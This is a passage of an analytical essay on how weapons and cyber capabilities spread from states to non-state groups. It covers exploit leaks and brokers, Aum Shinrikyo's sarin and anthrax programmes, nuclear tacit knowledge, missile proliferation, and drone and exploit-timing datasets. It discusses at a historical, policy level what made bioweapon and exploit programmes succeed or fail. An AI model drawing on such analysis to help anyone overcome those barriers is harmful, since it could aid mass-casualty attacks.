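A leak gives the exploit to everyone at once, including the people who can fix the flaw. The software's maker writes a patch, antivirus companies learn to recognise the exploit's code, and the number of vulnerable computers starts to fall. PGP, a free encryption program, was different because it stays useful however many people have it.

A hypothetical example shows how much a head start helps. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 60 days. The share still vulnerable t days after the patch's release is 2^(−t/60). With EternalBlue's dates, about 70% would have been vulnerable on the day of the leak, 62% when the coin miners started and 51% when WannaCry struck. After a year, 1.5% would still be vulnerable.

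The NSA's warning to Microsoft would thus have protected three computers in ten before the leak. The real rate was different, and patching does not proceed this evenly. Some owners update within days, while others run old machines that they cannot easily update or have forgotten about. The shortcut flaw stayed unpatched on some machines for years. In August 2010, the month of the patch, three of the 20 most common malicious programs on Kaspersky's list exploited it, according to eWeek's *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August*. Six years later, Kaspersky's customers still encountered that exploit more often than any other.

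An old exploit stays useful to criminals for longer than to spies, because criminals can steal from anyone who has not updated their phone, while a spy needs access to a particular person's phone. Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in Coruna in January 2024, almost two years before the criminals used the kit, and the kit could still earn them money. This may be why exploits pass from spies to criminals. An exploit's price should drop as it stops working on the best-protected targets, but it still works on many ordinary people.

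### What a copy leaves out

Some of DarkSword's users did not understand it well. Google's researchers saw one group, which was attacking people in Saudi Arabia, add support for newer iPhone software, but with errors that made the kit send phones the wrong exploit. The researchers suspect that someone else had written the update months earlier. The criminals using Coruna once put a test version online by mistake, which let Google read the kit's internal names. Buyers like these can use an exploit until it stops working, but then they need a supplier for a replacement.

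Groups can also learn from Coruna. Google warned that several now have advanced methods from it that they can adapt to newly found flaws. The exploit becomes less useful when Apple patches a flaw, but the knowledge of how to build exploits lasts longer.

By the 2020s some criminals were using zero-days themselves. In May 2023 the extortion group Cl0p used one in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. It is not publicly known whether the group found the flaw or bought it. A business program is generally much easier to break into than a fully updated iPhone, which can require using several flaws in sequence, so Cl0p's success does not mean that criminals had caught up with the best government teams.

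The organisation behind such an attack is even harder to copy. Stuxnet's makers needed to know which equipment Natanz used and how to damage it without alerting the operators, and criminals who reused the shortcut-file exploit got none of that knowledge from it. The political scientist Max Smeets argues that building such an organisation is hard even for states. No criminal or terrorist group is publicly known to have carried out comparable sabotage. The closest case is a fire at an Iranian steelworks in June 2022. Predatory Sparrow, which describes itself as an activist group, claimed responsibility, but many analysts suspect that it works for Israel.

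Criminals have built a different kind of organisation, suited to extortion. In May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide used a stolen password, without any exploit, to attack the business computers of the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days. So a group with rather ordinary tools can do serious damage, and a count of advanced exploits in criminal hands would miss this.

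### Brokers and spyware firms

A government that lacks the skill to find flaws can buy exploits from a *broker*, who buys them from the people who wrote them and resells them. Hacking Team's leaked emails show that it paid a Russian programmer $45,000 for a Flash exploit. A spyware company sells exploits together with servers, technical support and the software that reads the phone, so the customer needs much less organisation of its own. These companies generally say they sell only to governments, but they are themselves non-state groups, so some companies have had this capability for as long as they have been selling it.

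In the best-documented leak through this market, Peter Williams, who ran Trenchant, stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams's written contracts with the broker provided for an initial payment and further payments for support, which suggests the buyer expected to need help.

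Williams received up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million. The buyer may therefore have paid about a ninth of what the company lost. For buyers like this, the cost of developing an exploit is a poor predictor of when they can get it. The Justice Department did not name the components in its announcement, so any connection with Coruna is conjecture.

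The broker, Operation Zero, says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025). The US Treasury says the broker sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user (MeriTalk). In February 2026, on the day of Williams's sentencing, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that this was the first use of a US law against trade-secret theft. The sanctions bar Americans from dealing with Operation Zero and may deter Western programmers from selling to it, but they are unlikely to affect its Russian customers.

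### Export rules and a code of practice

Governments had tried to control this trade long before. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 governments that coordinate their export controls, added rules on *intrusion software*, defined roughly as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. The rules covered products that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself, because the governments wanted to reach companies like Hacking Team without outlawing every exploit a researcher held.

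The distinction did not reassure researchers when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015. The draft seemed to cover many of the products that companies use to test their own security by breaking in. A researcher who found a flaw might have needed a licence to explain it to the foreign company that could fix it, or even to a foreign colleague in the same office, and the flaw would have stayed open during the wait. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal difficulties, even though such contests pass the flaws on to the phones' makers.

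The objections were largely right, and the governments accepted many of them. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Better-worded export rules would probably not have prevented the cases here. EternalBlue and Hacking Team's tools were stolen, criminals copied the shortcut exploit after it was discovered, and Williams smuggled out what he sold. Export licences can restrain a company that wants to stay legal, but they also depend on the government that grants them. Italy had allowed Hacking Team to export widely, and withdrew that general permission only in 2016, after the leaked files had revealed its customers.

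The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in London in February 2024, focuses more on buyers. It brings together governments and companies, including Google, to agree on rules for the commercial trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 a group of governments endorsed a code of practice that calls for oversight of how states buy and use these tools, as well as controls on sellers. The code is voluntary, and a broker that advertises to non-NATO governments has little reason to follow it. But governments pay for much of the work that produces the best exploits, so they could require their suppliers to guard those exploits better, which would have addressed Williams's thefts more directly than an export licence.

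## Weapons that stayed largely out of non-state hands

Nuclear and biological weapons are the clearest examples of capabilities that stayed in government hands. Chemical weapons have spread a little, and portable anti-aircraft missiles have reached many groups, mostly in small numbers. Strong encryption, satellite imagery, small armed drones and software exploits all spread, so they don't help explain what keeps a capability in government hands.

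| Capability | State milestone | First non-state use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | July 1945 (American test) | None known | More than 81 years, unfinished |
| Biological weapon able to cause mass casualties | 1960s or earlier (United States, Soviet Union) | None known | More than 55 years, unfinished |
| Sarin, a nerve agent | 1938 (discovered in Germany) | June 1994 (Aum Shinrikyo) | 56 years |
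| Portable anti-aircraft missile | 1968 (Soviet Strela-2 in service) | March 1973 (rebels in Guinea-Bissau) | 5 years |

The lag for sarin depends heavily on the starting date. Germany never used sarin in battle, and Iraq did so only in the 1980s. Measured from Iraq's first use, the lag is about a decade or less.

### Nuclear weapons: material and skill

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) and people who can turn it into a weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis says a country needs fissile material, scientists, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

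No non-state group is known to have produced fissile material, which takes industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. A group could also try to buy or steal it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway, bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. One of its leaders reportedly made eight trips to Russia in 1994 with $15 million to spend on a bomb, but the cult never got one.

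The Manhattan Project's physicists also expected the material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

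MacKenzie and Spinardi made a broader version of this argument in a 1995 article. Equations, drawings and computer programs record only part of what a weapon designer knows. The rest is judgement, such as knowing when to distrust a computer model, which designers learn by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Countries that built the bomb later had to work out much of this judgement again, even when they had help. The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos and Britain had scientists there, yet their first tests came only in 1949 and 1952, respectively. If designers retire without training successors, some of the skill is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Someone could still build one, but would have to relearn much of the craft.

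*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons, mentions an American example of lost weapons knowledge. In the early 2000s the government wanted to make more of a material used in Trident missile warheads, but the specialists had retired, and the work ran into technical problems and rising costs. The United States eventually made the material again, so the loss was not permanent. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of such knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

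The main objection is that states with small programmes succeeded. South Africa's weapons workshop had only about 100 employees in the early 1980s, and the country built six bombs before giving them up. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience or access to classified information produced a design that government experts judged credible.

The objection is convincing for states, because a shortage of skill may slow a determined government but is unlikely to stop it. It is less convincing for terrorists, because South Africa had its own enrichment plant and years to work undisturbed, and the young physicists only had to produce a design on paper. No group is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb, so nobody knows whether a group that did would have the skill to use it. The lack of material is therefore the better explanation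 for the 81 years without a non-state bomb.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money and staff

Biological and chemical weapons do not require anything as scarce as fissile material, and Aum Shinrikyo had unusually good resources for making them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites Japanese government estimates that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. It had ministries like a government, and its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. The cult's chief chemist had a master's degree and reportedly joined because its research facilities were better than his university's.

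The authorities also left Aum Shinrikyo largely alone. Hughes (1998) notes in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism* that Japan's Public Security Investigation Agency, which monitored extremists, had no section for religious groups before April 1995. According to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

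Much of what is known about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, so some details rest on memories that are hard to check.

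The cult turned to biological weapons after its candidates did badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. That year members drove trucks past the parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases, spraying a liquid they hoped was a deadly toxin. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo, again with no known human casualties. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

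Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig project, thinks in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult probably never had a dangerous strain. Even with one, it would probably have failed to grow it, handle it safely or spread it. The case therefore shows that there were several obstacles, but not how hard each one was to overcome. The head of the biological work had studied viruses, not bacteria. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

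### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme went further. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, near the home of three judges who were hearing a property case against it. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. PSIA's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, an official Japanese account, gives 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. A fourteenth Tokyo victim died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

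The Combating Terrorism Center stresses how few people the cult killed, given its scientists, its money and the crowded trains. But Danzig and colleagues conclude that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The cult's main sarin plant was out of use after an accident the previous summer. The Senate staff also found that sympathisers in the armed forces had warned the cult of a police raid planned for 20 March, which led it to attack that day. With more time, the cult might have killed many more people, so the death toll is a poor measure of how difficult the chemistry was.

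When police arrested three cult leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled the weapons facilities, although the police were not looking for weapons. The leaders also did most of the important work themselves, which reduced the risk of leaks but kept more suitable people out of the programme. Even so, the cult persisted through years of failures and accidents. Danzig and colleagues therefore warn against taking comfort from a terrorist group's failed attempts, because a successful one may follow.

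### Why well-funded programmes failed

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted after the subway attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. In 2008 a US commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No biological attack on that scale occurred. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, Adalja (2015) writes that he had often lectured on how science had made biological weapons easier to produce, but had no answer that satisfied him when listeners asked why no large attack had happened.

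The book he was reviewing offers one. Its author, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum's, and interviewed participants in the American and Soviet ones. She argues that a programme's success depends less on money and materials than on whether experienced people can work together for years, share what they know and correct mistakes. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), also argues that secrecy makes this harder because it restricts who can talk to whom.

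A Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan received samples and detailed written instructions from the institute that had designed the weapon, but it still needed five years and a visit from the original scientists to produce it. In Iraq, the regime replaced many professional scientists with party loyalists. Iraq, South Africa and Aum all failed to produce what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a working weapon, one that causes mass casualties when delivered.

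Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out a weakness in using military programmes to judge terrorists' prospects. Armies want a weapon that has predictable effects and spares their own troops, but a group that wants only to kill civilians does not need to meet all of these requirements. In 1979, while the Soviet programme was still struggling to perfect its weapons, anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk. Hymans argues that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that this was an accident involving an unfinished weapon, which is true but does not answer Hymans's point that an unfinished weapon could cause mass deaths. Her evidence shows how hard it was to meet military standards, and a terrorist group might accept lower ones.

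### Published methods, kits and services

Aum's failures date from the early 1990s, and biology has changed a lot since then. Laboratories can now buy kits for procedures that once took long practice, and pay companies to do other work for them. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology has made tacit knowledge less of a barrier. Someone who once had to visit a laboratory to learn a technique may now be able to watch a video or ask a specialist online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI models can also supply some tacit knowledge, although experiments are needed to show how much this helps people in practice.

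*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry, but weaker evidence about biology, where Danzig thinks practical experience matters more.

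Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that kits simplify individual steps, but building a weapon requires a team to carry out many different steps over a long period. A user also can't learn from a kit why an experiment failed. Both sides could be right, because the barrier can fall a long way and still stop most groups. But Aum's experience is a weaker guide to a group's chances when that group can buy more of the work.

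### Few groups have tried

Most terrorist groups have never seriously pursued such weapons, so it is hard to tell whether technical barriers or a lack of interest kept attacks rare. Ten groups that each have a 10% chance of success would produce one success on average, as would two groups that each have a 50% chance.

The number of failures says little when there have been so few attempts. If n independent attempts with the same chance of success all fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on that chance is

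1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 95% after one failure, 45% after five and about 10% after thirty. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was Aum's, and the other was the 2001 mailing of anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who had access to materials and training that Aum lacked. That leaves one well-documented attempt by outsiders, so the details of what went wrong are far more useful than the failure rate.

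Groups have good reasons not to pursue these weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that groups which depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, adds that ordinary explosives are cheap and can be used on a date the group chooses, while a biological programme may take years and produce nothing.

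Motive also depends on how hard people think the task is. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Shoko Asahara, Aum's leader, suspected after his own programme's failures that the Americans had said such things to mislead groups like his. A tool that makes the work easier could therefore increase both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success. If both doubled, the expected number of successful attacks would quadruple.

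### Portable anti-aircraft missiles

Many armed groups have wanted shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, so lack of interest cannot explain why most have had so few. The Soviet Union introduced the Strela-2 in 1968, and by March 1973 rebels in Guinea-Bissau were shooting down Portuguese aircraft with Soviet-supplied missiles. The American Stinger also took about five years to go from army service to first use by the Afghan mujahedeen.

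The missile steers itself towards the aircraft, so firing one takes far less skill than designing one. A group can use the missiles after fairly short training but usually cannot make replacements, so it depends on a state sponsor, the black market or captured stocks.

By most accounts, the CIA sent the mujahedeen more than 2,000 Stingers. It spent much of the 1990s trying to buy back the unused ones, reportedly for $80,000 to $150,000 each, but hundreds were still missing in the mid-1990s. Those missiles probably became less dangerous as their batteries and other parts deteriorated, but age is not a dependable safeguard. In November 2002, al-Qaeda fired two Soviet-made missiles from the 1970s at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya. Both launched but missed, and it is unclear whether their age was the reason.

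After Mombasa, governments tightened their export rules, and the United States helped other countries secure or destroy tens of thousands of surplus missiles. These measures work only while a government controls its depots. Libya had acquired about 20,000 of the missiles by 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's government collapsed and looters took an unknown number. Even so, the State Department counts only about 40 civilian aircraft hit by such missiles since the 1970s, many of them in war zones, with more than 800 deaths. A group that uses up its missiles has to find another sponsor, seller or poorly guarded depot, whereas the Islamic State could buy more quadcopters from a shop.

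## What datasets of attacks and exploits show

A case history can date the first attack with a new weapon, but it is a poor guide to how soon other groups follow, and it usually omits the groups that never adopt the weapon. Researchers have counted enough cases involving armed drones and software exploits to help with both problems.

### Drone attacks since 2006

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. The list draws on Google alerts, weekly searches for news and research, the Global Terrorism Database, an online conflict map and another analyst's collection of Islamic State attacks. Haugstvedt left out attacks whose date, place or target could not be verified.

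Hezbollah carried out the first two attacks on the list, in 2006 and 2014. The yearly count first peaked in 2017, almost entirely because of the Islamic State's defence of Mosul and Raqqa. It did not pass that level until 2023, when Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and several Iran-backed militias were all attacking with drones. Because so many groups were involved, 2023 is a better date for routine use than 2017. That is 17 years after the first attack and about seven after the Islamic State first killed with a small drone. The totals include both Iranian-supplied aircraft and shop-bought quadcopters, so neither figure measures the lag for a single type of drone.

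The Houthis (431 attacks) and the Islamic State (257) account for 61% of the total, while many other groups appear only once or twice. 91.3% of the attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa.

The number of attacks has grown faster than the harm they cause. Defenders stopped 37.3% of the attacks on the list, compared with 21% in an earlier version published in 2020. The newer figure still includes the older attacks, so the share of recent attacks stopped must be higher than 37.3%. Haugstvedt found death tolls for 623 attacks, which killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack. But two attacks that also used missiles killed at least 200 of those people, and without them the average is below 0.5.

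Counts that use a definition of terrorism give different totals. Tilley, Shapovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Drone) Attacks*, found 253 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2020 and kept 173 after removing attacks by governments and cases with too little information about the drone. Cubukcu (2024) used a database built for the US State Department. To be included in it, an attack must in most cases have targeted non-combatants and been meant to intimidate a wider audience.

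| Count | Period | Attacks | Most active group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilley and colleagues | to 2020 | 173 | Islamic State, 61% |
| Haugstvedt | 2006–2023 | 1,122 | Houthis, 38% |
| Cubukcu | 2018 to September 2024 | 810 | Houthis, 40% |

A count that ended in 2020 could have made the Islamic State look like the typical non-state drone user. The sources also differ on single events. For a Houthi drone and missile attack on a military camp at Marib, Yemen, in January 2020, Haugstvedt reports 111 dead and 30 wounded, while Cubukcu reports 79 dead and 150 injured.

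### Two counts of the same country

The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two data series on drone attacks in Colombia. One is from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records political violence worldwide, and the other is from the defence ministry.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
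| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |

Part of the difference probably comes from who reports the attacks. ACLED collects reported information, whereas the ministry also hears from its own soldiers and police, including those in places that journalists rarely reach. The two may also count attacks differently. An ACLED event involves particular actors in one place on one day, so five bombs dropped on a police station in an evening can be one event, where a ministry might count five. The gap grew from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold, which would fit newspapers losing interest in attacks once they are common. But the ministry also missed an attack that ACLED recorded in 2023, so the official series is also incomplete.

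Both series rise from almost nothing to well over a hundred attacks in two years. By 2025 almost all of Colombia's major armed groups were believed to be using armed drones, and the number of municipalities affected had grown from 12 to 41 in a year. Routine use took about two years in Colombia, compared with 17 worldwide. Colombia is a much smaller area to cover, but its groups also started when drones were cheap and other groups had already worked out how to arm them.

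Drones have spread less evenly in West Africa. *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack* (Serwat, 2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence since 2023 by JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel. Islamic State West Africa Province, the most active drone user among the Islamic State's African branches, had carried out only 10 drone attacks since 2024. It is sometimes unclear whether an attack involved a drone. After the January 2026 attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, some reports described explosives delivered by drone and others described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades.

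Official statements gave high totals for Mexico but no details, so Haugstvedt could verify only 22 attacks up to 2023. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counted 221 from public information, including ACLED's data. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) reports that attacks by one cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, rose from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, then fell to 2 in 2025. Fifteen of the 20 came within 72 hours, so one short offensive accounts for most of the 2024 increase.

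According to a Small Wars Journal recap (2026) of a webinar on the same research, the 221 attacks are roughly 13% of all drone attacks by groups that the United States has designated as terrorist organisations. That share is probably too high, because unidentified groups carried out 136 of the 221 attacks and nobody knows how many of those groups are on the American list. The 85 attacks by named groups make up about 5%.

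### Which groups adopt drones

Lists of drone attacks contain only groups that already use drones, so they cannot show how those groups differ from groups that don't. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed tested which characteristics predict that an armed group will start a drone programme. Their data covered 998 groups from 1995 to 2019, including many that never had a drone. Ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Iranian sponsorship also made adoption more likely, and groups that attacked more intensively or trafficked drugs were more likely to adopt drones. Earlier writing had mostly described drone users as jihadists with territory in the Middle East and Iranian backing.

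The result makes sense, because an ally can pass on suppliers, spare parts and tacit knowledge. The Niamey attack may be an example. The Islamic State's newsletter credited its Sahel branch, but fighters in a video of the attack speak Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad. Serwat thinks experienced drone operators from the West Africa branch may therefore have come to help.

Ties between groups could also predict adoption without causing it. Allied groups often share a region, an enemy or a sponsor, and any of these could lead them to buy drones at about the same time. Press coverage may also matter. *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Swed, 2019) explains that the project's data come from open sources, and a well-connected group that publishes videos is easier to identify as a user than an obscure one. The evidence would be stronger if groups tended to adopt drones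 soon after their allies did, and sooner than similar groups whose allies had none. In 2022 Chávez and Swed presented a paper on how drone innovation spreads through such networks.

The predictors may also have changed. Chávez and Swed write in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that the early adopters were groups with unusual resources, and that from about 2013 better commercial drones made adoption possible for many kinds of militants and criminals. A state sponsor therefore probably matters less now for a group that wants only a small drone. The 1995–2019 data average over the years before and after 2013 and end before the surge in Colombia.

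### How long exploits used to stay secret

The exploits of most interest to governments are secret, so outsiders can rarely count them. But RAND, an American research organisation, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group that researched them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) uses this data to examine how long the flaws these exploits use stay unknown to the public and how often someone else finds them.

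SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that the flaws RAND studied stayed unknown for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became known within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Turning a flaw into a working exploit typically took 22 days. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws each year. EternalBlue, which the NSA used for more than five years, was therefore not an unusually long-lived secret. A government that kept an exploit in 2017 had more reason to worry that it would be stolen, or that a victim would notice it, than that someone else would find the same flaw by chance.

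*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) points out that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the period measured. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the rate was below 1% for the first 90 days. It also notes a more serious limitation, that RAND measured how often flaws became public. A rival spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret would not appear in the data.

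The sample came from one supplier and may have been unusual. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put an exploit's average life closer to one year and the maximum at about three. Exodus may have sold exploits for more closely studied programs, which would explain part of the gap.

Both estimates are now out of date. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, starting only from a rough idea of the flaw. One example does not give a new yearly rate, but the old rate was low mainly because few skilled people were looking in the same place, and AI agents remove that limit.

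### From disclosure to exploitation

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, has the longest data series on how soon attackers use a flaw once it is public. It measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation. A negative number means that attackers exploited the flaw before the patch came out.

| Year | Average days from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
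| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The figures up to 2023 come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the later ones from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the negative average to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

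An average time to exploit that includes zero-days can fall even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers always start exploiting zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 30 days after it. If the share of zero-days rises from 40% to 70%, the average falls from 10 days to −5. Better detection of zero-days would have the same effect, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* mentions it as one possible reason for the high share in 2023. Mandiant's series is good evidence that waiting for a patch protects people less than it did in 2018, but weaker evidence that attackers have become 70 days faster.

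VulnCheck, a security firm, measures the delay from when a flaw enters the main public catalogue. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which cover 884 flaws in 2025 and 495 in the following half-year.

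| Delay from publication to known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 24% | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

The share of flaws exploited within a month hardly changed, rising from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. Part of this drop may be due to a 45% rise in the number of newly published flaws from one half-year to the next. A larger supply of new flaws makes the exploited ones younger on average.

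The shortest delays come from Rapid7, another security firm. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average delay of three days in the third quarter of 2026. Rapid7 tracked only 43 flaws, all severe, and 34 of them required no password and no action by the victim. If Rapid7 counts only recently disclosed flaws, there has also been no time for long delays to appear. The two firms' results are compatible, because attackers exploit the most useful new flaws within days but also keep finding uses for flaws that are years old.

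The recent increase in exploited flaws seems to come mostly from flaws that are already public, judging by Google's figures. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). But attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, and Google's researchers attribute the rise to faster use of known flaws (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which reveals what the patch fixed. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, so AI is probably not yet the main cause.

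None of these series measures the lag between governments and criminals, because they combine all attackers. Criminals can also exploit a flaw before governments do. In 2025, several groups exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before there was a patch, and suspected Chinese espionage groups did so only afterwards. Google also attributed more zero-day exploitation to commercial spyware firms than to state espionage groups in 2025, for the first time since it began tracking this, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

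### How the counts can mislead

Haugstvedt's total for the Islamic State is almost certainly too low. Rassler estimates that the group carried out 60 to more than 100 attacks a month at its peak in spring 2017. At that rate, three months would bring 180 to more than 300 attacks, while Haugstvedt counts 257 in the group's whole history. Reporters could not reach much of the fighting, and when a bomb is dropped on a trench at night, there is rarely enough detail for a careful dataset to include it. Such gaps are probably largest early on, when few people are looking for a new weapon, so the counts may make its spread look later and more sudden than it was.

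Recorded exploitation can also surge because more observers are reporting it. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose sharply from 2024, in large part because three security firms had begun registering large numbers of flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. Some secret uses never enter the data, because a spy agency that uses an exploit carefully leaves nothing for a security firm to find.

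Definitions change even within one project. The share of drone attacks aimed at well-protected targets fell from 71.4% in the 2020 version of Haugstvedt's data to 57.8% in the 2024 version, partly because Haugstvedt re-examined each incident. Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that companies had announced some flaws in their own advisories before the flaws entered the catalogue. Attacks made between the advisory and the catalogue entry look like zero-day attacks in the data, even though the flaw was already public.

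The concentration of drone attacks in a few wars is harder to correct for. Hundreds of attacks by the Houthis reflect repeated decisions by one organisation with one main supplier, so they provide much less evidence about other groups than the same number of attacks by different groups would. Counting the groups that used drones each year would measure routine use better, but Haugstvedt's paper gives attacks by year and by group separately, so it does not provide that count.

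## How far cost, export controls and tacit knowledge explain the lags

American troops had backpack-sized armed drones about four years before the Islamic State killed with a small drone. Insurgents in Basra got detailed satellite photographs more than forty years after American intelligence did. Several political scientists have proposed explanations for such differences, but they disagree about whether the hard part of adopting a new weapon is paying for it, reorganising to use it, or building the industry and support it needs.

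### Money and organisational change

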